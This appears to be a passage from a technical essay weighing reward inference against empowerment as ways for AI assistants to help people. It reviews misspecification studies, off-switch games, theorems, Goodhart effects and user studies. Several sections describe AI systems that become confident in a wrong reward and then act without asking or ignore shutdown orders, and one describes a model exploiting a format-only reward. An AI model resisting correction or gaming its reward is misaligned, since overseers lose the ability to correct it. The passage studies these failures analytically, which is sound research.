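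They find a wrong β harmless because it changes the scale of the inferred reward but not its ranking of behaviours. This result assumes unlimited data. After a few observations, β matters a great deal, because a robot that overestimates how reliably people choose becomes confident too early. In the corridor example, a high β made the robot nearly certain after a single step.

### From a wrong reward to harm

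The damage a wrong reward does depends partly on how well the robot pursues it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They wrote these rewards by hand, so the results show what can happen after inference goes wrong, but don't measure how often it does.

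In one simulation, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the faulty one favours a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the average journey took longer because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

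For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at some level of capability. This happened even though the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases. For the other four, the true reward did not fall as capability increased. In the video game, for example, larger agents that learned to survive while shooting as little as possible also earned more points.

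Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Their comparison of larger agents with smaller ones shows that help can get worse as an agent improves, but not that people would have been better off without the agent.

A small case in *R$^2$PO* (2026) has a similar pattern. The paper trained a language model with a reward that checked only whether certain markers were present around its reasoning and its answer, while the final evaluation accepted each marker only once. Late in training, a model that had already mastered the format began to produce extra blocks of reasoning, which the reward did not penalize but which failed the evaluation. The paper then inserted such repetitions for ten training steps to test whether they would spread. The error rate rose to 0.875% with a standard training method and stayed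 at 0% with the paper's own method. The late onset fits what Pan and colleagues found, but this is a formatting fault, which is very different from an assistant working against someone.

### Can the robot protect itself?

Defenders of reward inference can reply that a well-designed robot would consider more hypotheses, detect when none of them fits, and ask before acting.

A longer list can help a lot. If the robot in the first example had given C a prior probability of 0.1%, the ten steps would have raised it to 99%. But a longer list can also include rewards that can't be distinguished by observing behaviour, such as those with the hidden bonuses. Restricting the list removes them, but may also leave out the true reward.

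The robot could instead try to learn the person's biases along with their reward, looking for the simplest joint explanation of both from a single stream of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this method will always find explanations that fit but are useless. For instance, someone who always chooses the best option under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the worst option under the opposite reward.

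To notice that none of its hypotheses fits, the robot has to check how well the most probable hypothesis predicts the person's behaviour, as well as compare it with the others. A person who wanted B would take each of the observed steps 30% of the time, so the chance of ten in a row is about 6 in a million, which should make the robot doubt its list of hypotheses. Freedman and colleagues similarly propose that a robot switch to some safe behaviour if the person does something the robot thought impossible.

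This check fails when a wrong hypothesis fits well. In the roadworks example, the robot's false belief that the person likes walking predicted their choice with probability 0.95, so a robot that looks only for poor fit would miss the error. Freedman and colleagues identify such reversals as the worst case for inference.

Monitoring the robot's actions instead of its beliefs has also been unreliable so far. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

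Asking before acting is the best-known defence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, switching off is worth 0, and the robot is unsure what U is. A rational person stops the action whenever U is negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

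People make mistakes with switches, however. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π̇ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. If the person might still overrule the robot by mistake, only the penalty remains, and the robot prefers not to ask.

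In the first example, suppose that helping the person towards B is worth 1 if they want B and −2 otherwise, and that they make the wrong decision about the switch 10% of the time. At first, the robot gives B a probability of 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.35 on average and acting is worth −0.5, and it waits. After ten steps, it is 98% confident that the person wants B. Acting now seems to be worth 0.94 and waiting only 0.88, so it acts without asking, and the person, who wanted C, loses 2. Acting first seems better than waiting at the eighth step, when the robot's confidence passes about 95%.

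Designers could keep the robot permanently unsure, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. A robot with a wrong model of the human is more certain than the evidence justifies, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

Later work generalizes the game, but the result still depends on the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies people with limited rationality and again finds that a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

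In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which errors in the robot's parameterized reward function remove its reason to obey. This could happen if every reward function the robot considers possible counts an action as good. An order to stop would not help it determine which reward function is right, and it could only interpret the order as a human mistake. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that the entire prior or reward function is correct. *Human Control* (2023) also warns that an inaccurate prior can lead the robot in an assistance game to ignore the instructions that would correct it.

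Deference is therefore useful while the robot is unsure, but it offers little protection once a wrong model has made the robot confident.

### How often it happens

None of these studies measures how often real assistants become confident in a wrong reward. Freedman and colleagues come closest, with 24 simulated cases for each of five kinds of wrong choice set. They measured regret, the reward a person lost compared with having a robot that was given their real options. Median regret was zero for all five kinds. Mean regret was at most 0.23 for four of them, but 2.06 for the kind that allows reversed beliefs, where a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounted for half of the total.

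These cases may understate the problem, because Freedman and colleagues drew the choice sets at random. They prove that some errors cancel out on average if the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, but real biases may not be balanced. When they simulated a more realistic bias, in which people consider only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.67. The robot was also less confident than it would have been with the right options, so a wrong model does not always produce overconfidence.

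The robot can become confidently wrong only if a mistake keeps pushing its belief in the same direction, as short-sightedness can, or if a single observation is very misleading, as with the roadworks. A wrong hypothesis must also fit the person's behaviour better than any other hypothesis the robot considers. This is probably uncommon in narrow tasks like Lunar Lander, where designers know almost everything about the reward and the robot has to find only one number. An assistant with open-ended tasks has to consider far more possible rewards, so the negative results of Skalse and Abate are much more likely to apply. None of the experiments on reward inference tests such an assistant.

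## What is proved about empowerment, on average and in the worst case

The main theorem about assisting people by maximizing their empowerment assumes that the assistant measures empowerment without error. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents it as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. The theorem concerns the reward of an average person, and it needs some repair before it holds even in that case.

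### A floor under the average reward

Theorem 3.1 states that if the horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J_\gamma(\pi_H)$$

J is the person's expected discounted total reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. β is the rationality constant from the Boltzmann formula, and e is about 2.718. The proof uses natural logarithms, so empowerment is in nats here (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

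Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the average reward J, which must be at least (e/β)√ℰ. Suppose β is 5 and the maximum possible reward is 1. An assistant that gives the person 0.2 bits of effective empowerment then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.20, and one that gives 0.4 bits guarantees at least 0.29. Both bounds would still hold if the person averaged 0.45 with the first assistant and 0.30 with the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show that maximizing empowerment maximizes reward, even on average.

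The average is over possible people, each of whom divides one unit of reward among all the states, with every division equally likely. This means no state is more popular than any other overall. With four rooms, someone who always stays in their favourite gets 0.52 on average, and someone who wanders at random gets 0.25. If people tend to want some states more than others, the proof needs a correction term that favours those states, which requires knowing something about people's goals.

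The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, meaning that for some behaviour of the person and the assistant, each state has a positive probability of occurring. It further assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, given how the assistant behaves. The method works without a human model, but its guarantee relies on the same model of human choice that causes problems for reward inference.

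The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, a person's action can reveal no more about where they will end up than about what they want. Second, a Boltzmann-rational person's action reveals a lot about what they want only if the choice makes a real difference to their reward. So if their actions reveal a lot about the distant future, their reward should be high.

### Problems with the scaling and the proof

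The printed formula for the rewards cannot be right. It sets the reward in each state to (1 − γ) times that state's share of the unit, minus 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Myers and colleagues say these rewards average zero, but they average −γ/|S|. With four states and γ = 0.99, that is about −0.25 per step, or −25 in total, whereas the proof requires totals between 0 and 1. The formula also makes the right-hand side of the theorem negative in this example, although the left-hand side cannot be negative.

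This looks like a slip, and dropping the 1/|S| term fixes it. Totals then lie between 0 and 1, although the rewards no longer average zero. (No reward can average zero and also never give a negative total, unless it is always zero.)

More seriously, the proof needs more than reachability. Suppose a person in a hallway chooses one of four rooms and can never leave it. Every state is reachable, and the choice provides almost log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about the distant future, the square root of which is 1.18. With β = 1, the right-hand side is at most 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality fails.

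The proof goes wrong here because it assumes that, for a given reward function, the person's early actions don't affect where they are in the long run. This assumption rules out permanent choices, where an assistant's mistakes matter most.

The proof's step from information about goals to reward also has a gap when β is small. With two rooms, one permanent choice and β = 0.1, the choice carries about 0.00042 nats of information about the person's rewards, but the lemma used in the proof allows at most 0.00035. Because the theorem is stated for every β, a stronger reachability assumption alone would not complete the proof.

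*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) restates the theorem for an AI agent's own empowerment, with the same scaling, but its J also includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. For an agent that chooses almost at random among four actions, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bonus is about 139, so we can infer very little about reward from a lower bound on J.

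Experiments have tested whether agents with more effective empowerment also earn more reward. In three of four kinds of web-browsing task they did, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. In a set of retail customer-service tasks, where every model succeeded less than 10% of the time, the relationship reversed. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages, and the empowerment estimate counted this as influence. These results suggest that the link is common but not dependable, though none of the tests involved an assistant empowering a person.

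The theorem also doesn't specify how close to 1 γ must be. Myers and colleagues used 0.9 as standard in their experiments. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied effective empowerment to a language-model assistant with γ = 0, the value furthest from the theorem's condition.

### The person who wants the fifth room

Even if the theorem about averages were fully repaired, an assistant could still fail some people completely. Suppose an assistant can open either four rooms or a fifth room, but not both. Opening the four gives the person log₂ 4, or 2 bits of empowerment, while opening the fifth gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits. An assistant that measures empowerment perfectly opens the four, even for a person who needs the fifth.

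If people's goals are spread evenly over the five rooms, this serves 80% of people, while opening the fifth room would have served only 20%. But anyone who wants the fifth room gets nothing, however many times they use the assistant. Better measurement doesn't help them, because there was no measurement error.

Changing the measure doesn't help either. Effective empowerment is zero whenever only one outcome is possible, so it can never be higher for the fifth room. The measure of power that Heitzig and Potham propose also gives 2 bits against 0.

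An assistant that infers goals would also open the four rooms if it knew nothing about the person. It would switch to the fifth once the person's behaviour was more than four times as likely for someone who wants that room as for someone who wants one of the other four. A goal-agnostic assistant ignores that evidence by design. In this example, the assistant that infers goals has the milder worst case as long as its model of the person is roughly right.

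If all five rooms started shut, the person who wants the fifth is no worse off than without help. But if the fifth was open and the assistant had to close it to open the others, that person goes from certain success to certain failure.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a worst-case theorem about mutual information, but the theorem addresses a different question. The paper studies an agent that practises before it is told its task. The agent learns a set of skills, or ways of behaving, that maximize the mutual information between skill and resulting state. The paper proves that the average of these skills is the best starting point if an adversary then picks the reward. Here, the best starting point is the one that minimizes the reward the agent still misses after adapting, plus a penalty for how far it had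 to adapt.

This guarantee depends on the agent learning the reward, which a goal-agnostic assistant never does. The person knows their own reward and can adapt, but the theorem's benchmark is only the best result their surroundings allow. Once the fifth room is shut, a person who wants it can do no better, so the closure doesn't count as a loss under the theorem. Eysenbach and colleagues assume an idealized form of adaptation and ignore approximation error. They also prove that the skills generally don't include the best behaviour for every reward, which is a single-agent version of the fifth-room problem.

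### What measurement error can cost

A simple bound does cover errors in measurement. Let ℰ(π) be the true empowerment under assistant policy π, and let ℰ̂(π) be the assistant's estimate. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the truth for every policy the assistant could choose. The assistant picks π̂, the policy with the highest estimate, while π* is the policy that is really best. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

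The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. So the assistant's policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If ε is 0.2 bits, the assistant might choose a policy worth 1.7 bits over one worth 2, but never one worth 1.5.

In a simple enough world, this is graceful degradation. Suppose people can reliably reach every open room and their goals are spread evenly over all the rooms. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of open rooms, so an assistant that loses at most 2ε bits keeps open at least 2^(−2ε) times the largest possible number of rooms. With ε = 0.1, at least 87% as many people reach their goals as would with a perfect assistant. Doing nothing is usually one of the assistant's options, so the number is also at least 87% of what it would be without help.

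However, nothing in the derivation is specific to empowerment. If ℰ is replaced with the person's expected reward, the same three steps show that an assistant whose reward estimate is within ε of the true value for every policy loses at most 2ε of reward. The bound therefore gives empowerment no advantage, and if anything it favours reward inference, because there it limits the loss of something the person wants.

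The bound for empowerment limits only how many bits of empowerment are lost. In the five-room example, ε is zero and the assistant loses no empowerment, yet one person in five gets nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a worse case with seven useless switches, in which the policy with the most empowerment blocks every goal.

The two methods could still differ in how large ε usually is, and the bound doesn't determine which method's is smaller. Reward inference from a wrong human model can have a very large ε, since the estimate may reverse the person's preferences. Empowerment estimates avoid that mistake but can be wrong about what the person can do or what their actions would lead to.

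Errors can also build up over time. An assistant that plans step by step often estimates the long-term value of each state and then moves towards the states with the highest estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994 for this case. If every state's value is within ε of the best achievable value from that state, the resulting policy loses at most

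$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

The assistant can lose up to 2γε at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 18ε at γ = 0.9, 198ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,998ε at γ = 0.999. This limit applies to any fixed score that adds up over time, including reward. It also applies to effective empowerment if the score for each step stays fixed while the assistant plans. Real losses may be far smaller, but the theorem of Myers and colleagues needs γ close to 1, where this limit on losses from errors becomes very weak.

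### Why the highest estimate is often too high

The 2ε bound requires the estimate to be accurate for every policy, not just most of them. Suppose an assistant can choose from 1,000 policies, the best of which is worth 2 bits. Its estimates are within 0.1 bits for 999 of them. The remaining policy is worth nothing, but the assistant estimates it at 3 bits and so would always choose it. Someone who checked a few policies at random would probably find the estimates accurate.

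This happens in a milder form even when no single error is unusual. Suppose two policies are each worth 1 bit, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 bits too high or too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1.2 bits in three cases out of four, so it averages 1.1 bits. With 100 equally good policies and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 bits.

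*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect as the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains it by Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that choosing the policy with the best estimate can lead to inflated promises even when the models are accurate and well specified, and even when analysts use separate parts of their data to choose and to evaluate.

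An inflated estimate does no harm if the chosen policy is still good, which depends on the kind of errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, optimizing the measure causes only mild problems. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value among the top-scoring options. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), constructs cases where the true goal is lowest when the measure is highest.

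It also matters where the errors occur. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measure is exact for options with true values above 1 or below −1. For options in between, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Almost all options with extremely high scores are then in-between ones with large positive errors, so their true value stays at or below 1 however high the score. Options with true values above 1 rarely score that high because no error raises their scores.

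All of this also applies to reward estimates. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a proxy reward can correlate with the true objective over some range of policies until an agent optimizes it hard enough to break the correlation. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach shares this problem with utility maximization, and they don't prove that soft maximization limits the damage.

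Maximizing empowerment would be safer in this respect if errors in empowerment were smaller or less extreme than errors in reward, but whether they are is an empirical question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that extreme errors were rare in the reward models it examined, so defenders of empowerment can't assume that reward estimates are the ones with extreme errors.

### What a theorem of graceful degradation would have to state

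A theorem that supported the argument for empowerment would have to guarantee something like

$$V_\theta(\hat\pi_\delta) \;\ge\; V_\theta(\pi_0) - f(\delta) \qquad \text{for every goal } \theta \text{ in } \Theta$$

V_θ is the reward of a person with goal θ, π₀ is the policy of giving no help, and Θ is the set of goals the theorem covers. π̂_δ is the policy the assistant chooses when its assumptions contain an error of size δ. The allowed loss f(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows gradually as δ increases.

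The guarantee has to be about reward, because a limit on lost bits doesn't protect the person who wants the fifth room. It has to hold for the policy with the highest estimate, because that policy may be much worse than a typical one. And δ has to describe mistakes that designers make, such as leaving out some of the person's possible actions or choosing too short a horizon.

For reward inference, the bound by Hong and colleagues limits the error in the inferred reward by the error in the human model. But it holds only under strict conditions and doesn't limit how much the person loses. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) comes closer to limiting that loss. It gives learning algorithms for a human and an assistant whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly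 as √T, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also shows that no tractable method can guarantee a better fraction. However, the guarantee applies to a human who uses the matching algorithm, so it doesn't cover what happens when the assistant misjudges the person.

No theorem of this kind can hold for every goal in every world. If the fifth room starts open, an assistant with no errors may shut it, so the inequality fails even at δ = 0. One fix is to consider only worlds where the assistant can open doors but never close them. Empowerment is then safe, but so is goal inference, because opening the wrong door leaves the person no worse off.

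The theorem would favour empowerment only if it covered worlds where helping with one goal can get in the way of another. It would also need a second result showing that reward inference, with comparable faults in its assumptions, can leave people worse off than f(δ) allows.

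## Experiments in which empowerment failed more mildly

No theorem shows that empowerment fails more mildly, so the case for this claim depends on experiments. Du and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2020, with a simulated person on a grid and with real people playing a video game. A 2025 study adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code.

### A block on the goal

In Du and colleagues' grid simulation, the person always heads straight for a goal square. Only the assistant can move blocks, and it sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. In one layout, two blocks trap the person in a corner. In the other, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

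Du and colleagues gave the goal-inference assistant a list of either two possible goals or every square. In some trials, they left the true goal off the two-goal list. The empowerment assistant sampled 1,000 possible sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. A rougher version measured only how widely the end states spread.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
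|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short list with the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, short list without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, long list | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, rough estimate | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The step counts leave out failed trials. This is probably why the long list looks faster than the short one in the centre, where the long list succeeded only half the time.

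Du and colleagues attribute the failures of goal inference to a deadlock in which the assistant covers the goal with a block, the person waits beside it, and the assistant learns nothing from the waiting.

An empowerment assistant can also put a block on the goal, since the four blocks always cover four squares. But when the person walks up to that block, the block limits where they can go next, so the assistant can raise their empowerment by moving it away. The person's position therefore guides the assistant to the right block, even though the assistant has no belief about the goal.

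In the centre layout, empowerment takes 87% more steps than goal inference with a short list of goals that includes the true one. Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on how often the list omits the true goal and how bad a failure is. If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference is faster on average only if its list omits the true goal less than about 0.5% of the time. If a stuck person could call someone over after 20 steps, that threshold would rise to about 27%.

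### How much of the failure comes from the baseline?

A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked exactly how the goal-inference assistant updates its probabilities, and the published paper still describes this only in words. The missing detail matters because waiting beside a block should be evidence of a person's goal. Someone who wanted to go anywhere else would normally keep walking.

Suppose the assistant expects a person whose goal is under the neighbouring block to stand still 90% of the time, and anyone else to do so 5% of the time. Even if it starts by giving the covered square a 1 in 24 chance of being the goal, seeing the person stand still for two steps raises that to 93%. An assistant with the long list could then move the block. Its failure in half of the centre trials therefore looks like a weakness of this particular human model rather than of goal inference in general.

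Helping is harder when the short list omits the true goal. If neither candidate goal explains the waiting, the assistant can't work out which square the person wants. It could still detect that something is wrong, because three steps of waiting would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance under either candidate. A goal-inference assistant that switched to empowerment at this point might keep most of its speed and avoid most of the failures, but Du and colleagues left such combinations to future work.

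The failure rate also depends heavily on the layout. Leaving the true goal off the short list caused 8 failures in 100 in the corner and 45 in the centre. In their reply to the reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Du and colleagues gave overall failure rates of 1% for the rough empowerment estimate and 18% for goal inference. Another reviewer objected that in both of the paper's test environments, having more reachable states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal. Du and colleagues agreed that some goals, such as one inside a tunnel, require a loss of empowerment.

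That objection is serious because the grid is close to an ideal case for empowerment. The goals are random squares, and clearing a path to one rarely closes off another for long. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, the state that scored highest on influence also scored highest on goal attainment only about half the time.

The grid experiment measures how bad the help gets, and empowerment does much better than this version of goal inference. Empowerment had no failures in 100 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The experiment also bears on reversibility, because the mistakes last even though they could easily be undone. It provides little evidence about how steeply or suddenly help gets worse, since it compares only a few kinds of error. The simulated person can't complain or switch the assistant off, so the experiment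 doesn't test what happens once somebody notices the failure.

### A copilot that makes a spacecraft easier to control

Du and colleagues also tested empowerment in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. A program called a copilot shares the controls and can override the player's actions. It receives the spacecraft's position and motion and the player's last 20 actions, but not the location of the landing site. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with a reward for landing at the site, and another with the same reward plus a small bonus for empowerment. They estimated empowerment from how far apart the spacecraft ended up in ten random simulations.

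They first paired the copilots with simulated pilots that each had a different fault. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Ordinary copilot | Copilot with empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
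| Only steers sideways | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped every pilot except the one that kept repeating its last action. The pilot that often took wrong actions did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than with none. All four pilots did better with the bonus copilot than with no copilot.

These figures come from the best copilot for each pilot, and Du and colleagues chose the weight of the bonus after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. Reporting the best of several results tends to exaggerate performance, probably more for the copilot with an extra setting to tune. This seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 8.5% and 30.7%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

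Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Du and colleagues varied which copilot people used first so that practice wouldn't favor either one. On average, participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

The survey results were more mixed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the copilot with the bonus 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, against 5.55 for the other copilot. Of the seven differences in ratings, only this one remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. Participants also reported more control over the spacecraft with it, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this could have been chance. When asked which copilot they preferred, they averaged 4.9, where 7 meant a strong preference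 for the one with the bonus. Some participants described a steadier spacecraft but less control over its sideways movement.

The study doesn't compare empowerment with goal inference as cleanly as the grid simulation does. Du and colleagues told the reviewers that a copilot that sees the player's recent actions will implicitly try to infer the landing site, and both copilots in the study saw those actions. The reward for landing was also necessary, because a copilot that gives too much weight to empowerment hovers instead of landing. The result is therefore better evidence for adding empowerment to implicit goal inference than for replacing goal inference with empowerment.

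The landing experiment is also mainly evidence about average performance. Each landing was scored only as a success or a failure, so the success rates don't distinguish a gentle crash from a violent one. In sample games, the copilot with the bonus slowed the spacecraft down, which gave players more time to correct mistakes, while the ordinary copilot sometimes steered away from the site against the player's wishes. This suggests that the bonus made errors easier to recover from, but Du and colleagues didn't measure recovery. They also report no success rate for participants playing alone, so the only comparison with unassisted play comes from the simulated pilots.

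### Stopping a code suggestion early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied empowerment to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant suggests what comes next as a person writes code, and the person can accept or reject each suggestion. The assistant learns to complete the predictable parts and stop where the person has a decision to make.

To create training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point. They then use a language model to calculate how likely the real continuation is, given only the text before the cut. The model doesn't see the programming problem. The assistant trains on the longest continuation that satisfies

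$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here ℓ₁:ₙ is the text so far, i is the length of the continuation in tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), and π̂ is the probability that the language model gives the continuation. Ellis and colleagues require this probability to stay above 2^(−η), so a higher threshold η allows less predictable continuations.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.3 and 0.2, each given the tokens before it. The first three together have a probability of 0.94, the first four 0.28, and all five 0.056. In simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η at 0.32, which requires a combined probability of at least 0.80, so the training example would end after three tokens. In their study with people, they set η at 4, which lowers the minimum to 0.0625, so the example would also include the fourth token, even though the model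 gave it a probability of 0.3.

The connection with effective empowerment comes from an inequality:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The left-hand side is how much the person's next token reveals about the later text ℓ⁺, and the right-hand side is how unpredictable that token is. If a token is easy to predict, writing it gives the person little influence over the program, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't always give them much influence. The name of a temporary variable, for example, may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The assistant may therefore stop for trivial choices as well as important ones.

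### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested three assistants on 554 problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer knew the problem and could write up to ten tokens at a time. The baselines were assistants without extra training, some of which had a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The next table compares the percentage of correct programs for the empowerment method and the best baseline in each case.

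| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: empowerment | Best baseline | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: empowerment | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The empowerment method came first in all six comparisons, although its lead for Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer was within the margin of error. The abstract of the 2025 version gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. That looks too high, because the largest such improvement in the detailed results is about 191%. The version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, omits the figure from its abstract.

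Mistakes are unusually serious in the simulation because the programmer can't change earlier code, so any bug in a suggestion it accepts stays. The programmer also often failed to notice bad suggestions. Short suggestions are easy to accept even when they are wrong, and the Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant with a ten-token limit, but only 32% from the empowerment version. It produced correct programs 16% of the time with the untrained assistant and 28% of the time with the empowerment version.

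Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to work on one of two Python problems. Each person spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, built on Llama-3.1-8B. The other was Llama-3.1-8B without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the study knew which was which.

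Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015 one-sided, or about 0.03 two-sided). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the baseline, a relative increase of 31%. Both rates are low by commercial standards. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users accept about 30% of suggestions from a completion tool by the software company JetBrains.

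The empowerment assistant also made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, about 208 per person compared with 333. People therefore accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21, despite the higher acceptance rate. They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91 with the baseline.

This reduction in deleted text is the study's most direct evidence of milder errors, but it may only reflect shorter suggestions. The empowerment assistant's suggestions averaged 43.6 characters, compared with 82.2 for the baseline's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from the empowerment assistant and 16% of the text they accepted from the baseline. So although each mistake was smaller, mistakes may have made up a larger share of the accepted text. A baseline with equally short suggestions would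 have helped show whether length explains the reduction.

The study with people therefore measured how much work it took to undo errors and which assistant people liked. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved the problem with each assistant, or how they did without one. The preference for the empowerment assistant is only weak evidence that its failures are mild. *Who's in Charge?* found that a model trained to predict people's preferences sometimes favoured potentially disempowering answers even when better ones were available.

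### Why stopping early costs little

If a coding assistant stops too soon, the person types the rest. If it continues past a decision the person would have made differently, they have to spot the mistake, delete it and still type the rest. They may also miss the mistake, which can be much worse.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, work out when an assistant should leave a gap for the programmer to fill. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, C_gap the cost of filling a gap, and C_wrong the cost of correcting a wrong guess. Guessing costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average, so a gap is better when

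$$p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{gap}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

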